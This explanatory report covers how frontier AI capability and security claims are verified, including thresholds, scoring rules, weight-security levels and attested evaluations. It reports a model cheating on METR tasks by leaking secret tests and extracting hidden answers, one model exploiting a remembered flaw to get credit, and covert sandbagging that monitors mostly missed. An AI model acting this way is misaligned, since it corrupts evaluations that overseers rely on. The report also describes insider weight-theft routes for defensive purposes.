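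Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Test conditions may explain some of the disagreement with OpenAI, which let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two teams may also have defined "hardened" differently.

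A strict reader could object that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems. OpenAI's reading is safer because waiting for a dozen successful attacks would leave a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But another developer could read the same words strictly, find its model below the threshold and avoid the cost of the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the designation. Its Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation on the safeguards, and its leadership decided they were sufficient for a public launch. Outsiders can read the reasoning but can't yet verify the strongest evidence, which comes from the expert tests. OpenAI is withholding the product names, configurations and exploit methods needed to repeat those tests, with good reason, because the flaws may remain unpatched.

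A version of the threshold that an assessor could check might count a model as Critical if it produces working exploits for at least 5 of 10 listed, fully updated products. The model would have 72 hours and a stated computing budget for each product, with no human hints. These numbers are invented, and experts would argue about them, but they could do that before testing a model instead of arguing afterwards about what "many" means.

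The designation had practical effects. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening its protections. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored every internal run in which Astra used tools, and paused work that didn't comply. At launch, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The threshold applies during development as well as after release because a model can do damage before customers use it.

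### How scoring rules move the result

Scoring rules can change a measured ability more than a new model does. METR (2026) found this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. It doesn't measure how long a model can keep running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

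Sol often cheated. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. (A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits.) METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

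| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the estimate reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks the model completes within the rules |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success when the model doesn't cheat |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Getting the required result by any means |

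An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Out of ten tasks that each take a person eight hours, a model solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is probably below eight hours. Discarding the cheated attempts leaves four successes out of six, or 67%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. Both of these rates imply a horizon above eight hours. METR's tasks take people a day at most, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours are far outside the range it tested. Discarding cheated attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

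How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the threshold. If the threshold concerns the ability to do AI research, a stolen answer is not evidence of that ability, but it also doesn't show that the model would have failed without cheating. If the threshold concerns hacking, stealing the answer may be the most relevant thing the model did. It is best to fix the flaw in the task and run the test again. An assessor who can't do that should report the result under each rule for counting such runs, as METR did.

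METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own data.

### What a change of harness does

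On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information Astra keeps available during a long task. Because both scores were published on the same day, the gap between them does not measure progress over time.

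The Standard score is better for comparing models, because no developer gets help from its own software. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer could achieve with the model and the developer's tools together. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous ability, but evaluators testing one would have to make the same choice. They should usually judge the model by the higher score, because an attacker has no reason to use a neutral harness if a better one is available.

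If a threshold set a pass mark of 80% without specifying the harness, one assessor could place Astra above it and another below. A baseline should therefore name a standard harness for comparisons and require the developer to report the best result it can get with any other harness.

### Why a low score doesn't prove inability

A model can fail a test because the assessor used poor prompts, the wrong tools or too small a budget. GPT-4 Turbo's early failures on memory exploits are one example. Astra's browser exploit is another, because Astra would have failed if the test had stopped after 24 hours. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Extra training, longer runs or different software could reveal more.

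Safety training can also hide an ability, so OpenAI's tests of the Critical threshold in biology report results from a *helpful-only* version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Even then, the score may still not be meaningful. In one test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't told this. Picking at random would be right 20% of the time, yet both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra scored 0%. A score so far below chance is hard to read as a measure of biological skill. OpenAI has since retired the test.

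A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's researchers tested whether they would notice this by telling two models, Astra and Sol, to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system then looked for signs of sandbagging in each model's written reasoning on the questions the model had deliberately got wrong.

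When the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On a software benchmark, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice test. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

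Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it would sandbag on its own initiative. When the researchers told it only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it didn't hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice test. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor than Sol's, so an assessor would need other evidence. For example, a sudden jump in scores after a little extra training on the task would suggest the model already had the ability. This test requires more access than outside testers usually get, and if scores didn't jump, that wouldn't prove the model lacked the ability.

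The claim that a model is below a capability threshold is hard to support, as are other claims of absence. OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High for AI self-improvement has to rely on limited scores. For example, Astra scored 78% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, below OpenAI's mark for High. With so few tasks, sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points, and better elicitation might also have raised the score.

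### Leaked and withheld test data

High scores can mislead too, because a model may have seen the answers in training, a problem known as *contamination*. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the browser component V8 into working exploits. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw in the same software and earned full credit by exploiting that instead. The result shows that Astra can attack old software using what it remembers, but not that it could exploit a flaw it had never seen.

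OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is much better evidence of the ability described in the threshold.

Test software can leak answers as well. In the protein test, some unfinished versions of the model inferred from a software label containing "single_true" that only one candidate was correct. A developer can find such leaks by reading records of what the model did, but not by looking at the final scores.

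An outside body can reduce contamination by keeping its questions secret. NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme in July 2026 to test models on data withheld from developers. AITE scores should therefore predict how a model handles new problems better than public benchmark scores do.

Keeping the data secret prevents outsiders from checking it for wrong answers or badly worded questions. The data also has to stay secret during testing. If an evaluator sends the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer could record them. The evaluator would then need a binding promise that the developer won't keep the questions, a copy of the model to run itself, or new questions for each round. The evaluator could publish retired questions so that others could judge their quality.

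### The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a group led by the US National Security Agency (NSA) develops a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Models above a threshold, which is also classified, become *covered frontier models*. The government then asks developers to give it access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

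The order is public, but the definition of a covered model is not. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the testing framework in August without releasing it. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

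There are plausible reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing the tasks could show attackers which weaknesses the NSA considers most serious, and developers could train their models on the published tasks. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should remain classified. But she objects that the government has also kept the criteria secret, so a developer can't predict whether its model will face a review.

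Export controls show that the government can tell companies which products its rules cover while keeping its methods of assessment secret. For decades it has published limits for this purpose, such as the length of an encryption key. De Mooy wants the same for AI, with public categories of capability and a public standard of evidence. She warns against relying on a simple number such as the computing power used in training, because developers can stay just under the limit or add abilities later with training that takes little computing power. The government can use such a number to choose which models to examine, but not to determine which are dangerous.

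De Mooy also asks what happens when the 30 days run out, who chooses the organisations that get early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. About 100 organisations had access when she wrote, but no criteria for choosing them had been published. She proposes two measures that would not reveal the test questions: releasing the model at the deadline unless the government invokes a specific legal power, and publishing yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews.

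*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) focuses on the NSA Director's power to both set the standard and decide which models meet it. This leaves nobody outside the agency with the authority and expertise to catch a mistake. If the benchmark used a weak harness, for example, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and only the agency that chose the harness would be able to notice.

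Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would be less independent of the government, since they work for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. Even so, a second team that could rerun the classified tests would make errors easier to find, without requiring the government to publish anything.

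On 10 November, two members of Congress introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA reviews mandatory for covered models. A developer could release its model if the government missed the review deadline, which partly answers De Mooy's question about deadlines. The bill would not separate testing from the NSA's advice on release, since deployment would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations.

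### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned proposal, would replace developers' separate thresholds with one public scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

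| System | Who sets the threshold | Who decides whether a model meets it | Is the threshold public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA-led group | NSA Director | No |
| Common hazard scale (proposed) | Several federal agencies | Not specified | Yes |

A common scale would stop developers from choosing their own definitions of danger and let buyers compare the ratings of two models. Testing the scale against real incidents is also a good idea, because if a model had broken into a company's network but was rated at the lowest cyber level, the agencies would know that the level was wrong. But the proposal leaves open who would assign a model to a level. Federal examiners would check whether a model's safeguards match its risk, so Liu's objection could apply again if the same agencies wrote the scale and rated the models.

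The scale is inspired by the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Those are easier to apply because an inspector can measure how much radioactive material a building contains or identify the organism in a freezer, whereas a model's measured ability depends on the harness, the budget, the treatment of cheating and the effort put into elicitation. The agencies would have to standardise these conditions along with the levels, and repeat the tests when better tools appeared, because a new harness could move a model up the scale without any change to its weights.

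## Security levels for protecting model weights

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer usually has to protect the weights better, because the developer can't monitor a stolen copy, block its users or switch it off.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which the weights may reveal. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly; the models came from Meta and Mistral.

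The requirement to protect model weights applies to the developer's organisation, because testing a model cannot show whether its weights are secure. The model gives the same answers whether the weights are kept in a guarded data centre or on a laptop, and whether or not someone has stolen them. The requirement no longer applies if the developer publishes the weights.

### Five levels defined by the attacker

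RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should stop. To decide which measures belong at each level, its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the data centre. They interviewed about 30 security and AI experts and rated each attack's feasibility for each type of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the attack it prevents. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

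| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access only for relevant staff, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, a log that nobody can edit, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Weights in a few central places, software that lets staff use them without copying them, two independent layers of security |
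| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

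### An insider's route through the levels

Suppose an engineer who fine-tunes a model decides to sell its weights. She has a valid account and needs it for her work.

At SL1, an employee whose work requires access to the model weights can probably steal them by copying them. Encryption doesn't stop her because she has authorized access, and the developer trusts its staff to keep sensitive files on company devices. The log records that her account opened the weights, which may help the police later.

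At SL2, staff are not allowed to copy the weights from the servers to a laptop, and they have to confirm their identity repeatedly with a hardware key. But the whole development team still has access, and researchers may have made untracked copies on other internal servers. RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, she can no longer read the weights directly and has to work through software that runs or trains the model for her. This software is hard to design safely. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position, which looks harmless but would let a short script retrieve every weight and rebuild the model. Sensitive actions also need a second person's approval, so to steal the weights she has to find an accomplice or a flaw in the software.

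SL4 is designed for an attacker who finds a flaw, so it limits how fast data can leave the machines. RAND's experts disagreed about whether this works, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, and the model serves 10,000 users at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. The answers alone need 2 megabytes a second. An attacker who could use all of that bandwidth would extract the weights in about 12 days, but hiding in 1% of the traffic would take more than three years. A research machine limited to 10 kilobytes a second would take over six years to leak the same weights, even at full speed. A rate limit therefore protects research machines well, but on a busy public service it works only if someone notices unusual traffic.

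At SL5, an employee never works alone with the weights. The weights are on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers, and strict rules on moving data keep the employee from carrying large amounts out of the room. RAND says that developers need more research before they can meet SL5 while serving customers.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Software that prevents copying eases the problem, because researchers who can't read the weights pose less risk.

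### A draft standard for the fifth level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March as a preliminary draft. The online edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in 10 families. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

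The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that developers have to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The weights are kept in *weight enclaves*, isolated areas of a network that has no external connections. A physical bandwidth limit restricts how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. The engineer would need the highest of five vetting grades to enter a protected area without an escort, and a second person would have to be present.

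Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance connection between sites can withstand an attack by a state. If none can, training a model across several sites may become infeasible. They also treat the model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, but defer measures specific to that threat to later versions.

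The draft is weaker as a verifiable baseline because the developer's own chief security officer, or the manager responsible for security at the site, accredits the building.

### RAND's control guide and later work

RAND has also published *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for AI systems in general. It arranges the controls by phase of a system's life (design, develop, deploy, operate) instead of by attacker. It defines baseline controls as those every system must have, and lifecycle controls as those that adapt and extend the baseline in each phase. The guide ranks the lifecycle controls by how much risk they could reduce, using a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, but presents this ranking only as a starting point.

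Each control in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* has an identifier, which makes it easy to cite in a contract. COP.PIS-2, for example, requires cameras and access logs at computing facilities, with records kept for 90 days. An assessor can check the retention period by asking for a recording from 89 days ago. HT.ACA-1 is harder to check because it gives staff access to sensitive data "only as needed", and two assessors could easily disagree about what an engineer needs.

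RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, applies the five-level scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems and lists 44 ways to steal them. These secrets are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can pass some of them on in a short conversation, which limiting bandwidth would not prevent. RAND calls this newer framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so it isn't a standard either.

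### The EU code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security commitment applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones. Signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, according to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The article lists measures including protection against insiders, independent external reviews, red teaming and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

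"Adequate" is on NASA's list of unverifiable terms, and the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (10 July 2025), only partly makes up for the word's vagueness. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. That rules out obviously outdated security, but an assessor still has to decide what the state of the art is.

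Providers may follow the voluntary code or show compliance with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's duties are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the code's third draft with what leading developers had already promised. It draws on public documents, so it can establish what a company says about its security but not whether an engineer could steal the model weights.

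### Where developers stand

Outsiders have estimated developers' levels without being able to check them. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI laboratories at SL2 or SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the leader of the SL5 Task Force says that the laboratories' levels are not publicly stated and offers only a personal estimate. The speaker also says that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, although this was becoming less common. If so, those laboratories fell short of SL2 at the time, because SL2 allows weights only on servers.

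A developer's description of its protections, such as OpenAI's account of encrypting and monitoring GPT-6 Astra, isn't enough to determine its security level. RAND's measures include encryption from SL1 upwards and monitoring from SL2, in stronger forms at each level. To assign OpenAI a level, an assessor would need to know who holds the encryption keys, whether the weights stay encrypted while the model runs, and how many people can bypass the monitoring.

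### Checklists, penetration tests and monitoring

The most repeatable way to verify a level is to check its controls one by one. RAND's SL2 suggests that staff devices install security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21. At SL3, every path from a public area to the servers must go through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and two assessors who walk through the building should reach the same answer. Assessors can also use existing lists of controls. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends several for protecting weights, including the high-impact baseline from NIST's catalogue. RAND builds such lists into its levels, with NIST SP 800-171 at SL3 and FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general baseline for cloud services, at SL4.

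An assessor using a checklist should report the weakest route to the weights instead of the percentage of controls in place, because a developer with 99 of 100 controls could still lose its weights through the missing one. RAND points out that an extra, poorly protected copy of the weights gives a thief a way in even if security is otherwise comprehensive, and that strong defences against hacking don't compensate for weak defences against bribery.

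In a penetration test, hired experts try to break in. At SL2, RAND requires an accredited outside organisation to run the test. At SL3 it asks for an elite external team that has "substantial funding" and access to the system's design and code, and that also tests what an insider could do. At SL4 the testers also try repeatedly to get the weights out. As with red teaming, a failed attempt supports a claim only about attackers like the testers, so the report has to state how many testers there were, how much time and money they had, and what access they started with.

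A requirement for such a test, with invented numbers, could read: "Ten experienced testers, with one engineer's account, the full design documents, 60 working days and $1 million, shall not move more than 1 gigabyte of weight data off the protected servers." Giving the testers an account at the start lets one test measure what a spy who bribes the engineer, a hacker who steals her password, or the engineer herself could do with that access.

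Both methods cover only the days of the assessment. A researcher could make an unauthorised copy of the weights the following week, and continuous monitoring is needed to find it. RAND's SL2 includes searches of the company network for stray copies, and SL3 adds automatic alerts for unusual behaviour and regular comparison of each machine with an approved configuration. An outside assessor could receive the alerts or check the log at random times.

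A log with no alerts is weak evidence that nobody has stolen anything. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. An assessor can test the monitoring by staging thefts with dummy files. If the monitoring catches all of 60 staged thefts, the assessor can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that it misses fewer than 5% of similar thefts. A thief using a method unknown to the assessor could still go unnoticed.

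A sensible order is to start with the checklist, which is cheap and reveals the obvious gaps, then pay for the penetration test, and then use monitoring to check whether the result still holds a month later.

### Ten testers and a state

If the ten testers work for three months and fail, they will have put in 30 person-months. The attacker in the draft SL5 standard has 1,000 people working for two years, which is 24,000 person-months, or 800 times as much.

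Even a much larger test team would lack some of a state's methods. RAND's list of attacks includes extortion, tampering with equipment before delivery, and training an agent for years to get a job at the target company. A test team can't threaten an engineer's family. It also can't try attacks it doesn't know about, and several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

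The price of an attack is an unreliable guide to who can carry it out. RAND points out that if an attack needs a $500,000 browser exploit, a state may already have it from an earlier operation and can use it again at very little cost. The price is a better guide for a gang that has to buy everything new.

The testers' failure is still useful evidence about attackers with similar skills and methods, such as a criminal group. For SL4 and SL5, an assessor has to rely more on the design. A physical limit that makes copying the weights take six years would slow a state as much as a tester, provided the limit works and the attacker can't reach the hardware.

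### What to publish

Publishing a full report on a penetration test would help attackers steal the weights. It would describe the weaknesses that the testers found, some of which may take years to fix if they are in the chips or the building. Details that look harmless could also help an attacker, who might break into the company that supplies the door locks or bribe someone on a list of people with access. RAND's measures for SL4 include restricting sensitive details of the security system, so a developer that published everything to prove it had reached SL4 would not meet that level.

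Publishing a certification result can help an attacker, even without further details. A foreign intelligence service that sees "Certified at SL3" learns that the developer designed its defences to stop criminals and insiders. This risk seems acceptable, since a capable service could probably find this out anyway, while customers and regulators couldn't.

A developer could publish the test's scope, date and verdict, along with the testers' budget and starting access, and show the findings only to a regulator or another cleared assessor. Readers would then know how hard the testers had tried, but would still have to trust the people who saw the findings.

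### Whether anyone can certify a level

One objection to RAND's levels is that definitions based on attackers are too vague to certify against. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state hackers, but RAND doesn't specify a probability for "likely" or how many attempts the system has to survive. If "likely" meant an 80% chance of stopping each operation, five independent operations would have a 67% chance of at least one success. Two assessors could therefore agree on the facts about a system but disagree on whether it meets SL4. RAND itself describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

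The usual alternative is to certify against a list of controls, but lists go out of date, partly because attackers are improving. RAND expected its own list to need corrections, especially to the measures specific to AI. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme to reach SL5, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Astra's browser exploit supports the warning. A criminal gang with a similar model would be more dangerous than the gangs RAND's experts had in mind in 2024, and that year's SL3 measures may no longer stop it.

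This example also shows that defining levels by attacker gives an assessor grounds to say that a list of controls is too short. Under a checklist alone, a developer that still had every control on the 2024 list would pass, even though its weights were less safe than before.

The draft SL5 standard combines the two by describing an attacker and then listing controls. A certificate could also combine them by specifying the attacker, the edition of the control list, the test that the system withstood and an expiry date. This seems workable for SL1 to SL3, because the experts mostly agreed on the measures and testers can imitate many of the attackers. For SL4 and SL5, an assessor could certify that the controls are in place, but not that they would stop a state.

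Someone would also have to keep the list of controls current. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators draw on the national security community, which knows more than most companies about how states attack. Those experts may be unable to explain why they want a control, since the explanation could reveal an attack their own side uses. Developers would then have to accept some controls without being told the reason for them.

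## Proving which system was tested

A test result applies only to the weights, system prompt, filters and tools that the assessor tested, but customers use whatever the developer is serving that day. Suppose MailAgent 2.3 passes a test in September because only 3 of 500 attacks succeed. In October the vendor switches to a cheaper model without changing the product's name. The September report is still accurate for the version tested, but customers can no longer buy that version.

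Developers don't want to solve this by giving the assessor a copy of the model, because a thief could copy the weights. But testing on the developer's own servers exposes the assessor's secret questions. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of frontier weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

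### Fingerprints of the model

The simplest way to identify a model is by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's weights file that changes whenever the file changes. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights, and in practice nobody can later find a different file with the same hash.

A hash of MailAgent's weights alone isn't enough to identify the tested system, because a new system prompt or filter could also change how it responds to attacks. The vendor could list the hash of every component, along with settings such as the temperature (how random the model's wording is). A hash of that list would then identify the whole configuration.

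A hash shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. Saving the same weights in another file format produces a new hash, and so does retraining the model from scratch. A hash also identifies a file rather than a running program, so a dishonest vendor could publish the hash of the tested model and serve a different model.

### Running the test in protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or secure enclave, can connect the file to the running program. It is a protected area of a computer that encrypts the memory of the programs inside it, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter them. Its evidence is an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software is running. Trask and colleagues describe how this works:

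1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it.
3. The assessor sends a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
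4. The assessor compares the hashes with those of software they trust. If they match, the assessor sends the test in encrypted form, and the developer makes the same check before sending the weights.

The hashes are useful only if outsiders can read the source code and build exactly the same program from it. Otherwise, the assessor would know that the software hadn't changed but not what it did.

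*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that verifies both which model was tested and which model users are later served. The developer and the auditor each load encrypted files into an enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A public log stores the statement. When the developer later starts the service, another enclave hashes the weights and shuts down if they aren't the audited ones. Users receive a signed record with each answer, linking the answer to the model and its audit result.

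The researchers tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with a less compressed version on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
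|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs on a toxicity benchmark | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The extra cost matters little for a short test, since 100,000 tokens from the enclave still cost less than $6, but generating them would take about 15 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Trask and colleagues cite measurements by the chip maker Nvidia in which its H100 enclaves had a computing overhead below 5%.

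The difference in accuracy is a bigger problem for a certificate. The enclave version scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the GPU version, partly because it was compressed and partly because it could process less text at once. The prototype can sign a statement that a compressed model came from a particular original, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. If a developer tests the compressed version and sells the original, the assessor should ask for a test of the original too.

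### Keeping both sides' secrets

In August 2026, Google announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model. The evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, runs code in the enclave only after both sides have approved it.

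Code is hard to approve when it is secret. Google doesn't want to reveal how it runs Gemini, but AVERI needs to know that Google's code won't copy the prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two sets of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave.

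The pilot didn't fully prove which system was tested. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source operations was too much work, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", according to the technical report quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce Google's build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google on several points that the design was supposed to let it verify.

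No safety score for Gemini was published, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. It still clearly improves on OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and UK AISI, in which GPT-2, an old open model, answered five questions from a public dataset. According to MINT Research, the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

On 27 March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on the same problem. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, for example for national security reasons. The findings are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement contains no results, and CAISI was not among the named partners in Google's pilot.

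NIST's AITE programme takes a simpler approach, with NIST holding the secrets as a trusted third party. According to MeriTalk, data owners submit test sets, developers submit models, and NIST returns the measurements. This avoids the work of approving hidden code, but both sides have to trust NIST with their material.

### What a valid attestation can miss

An attestation can verify only what it measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them high severity, in a system that Meta built to run AI features on private messages inside enclaves. For example, the system loaded some settings after the enclave had measured its software, so an insider at Meta could have used those settings to run malicious code and the attestation would still have looked valid. The attestations also lacked a new random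 number for each connection, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its attestation indefinitely on a fake server.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the issues as implementation mistakes rather than fundamental flaws in TEEs, but expects other systems to repeat them. An assessor should therefore try to break the attestation, for instance by changing a setting and checking whether the enclave's report changes.

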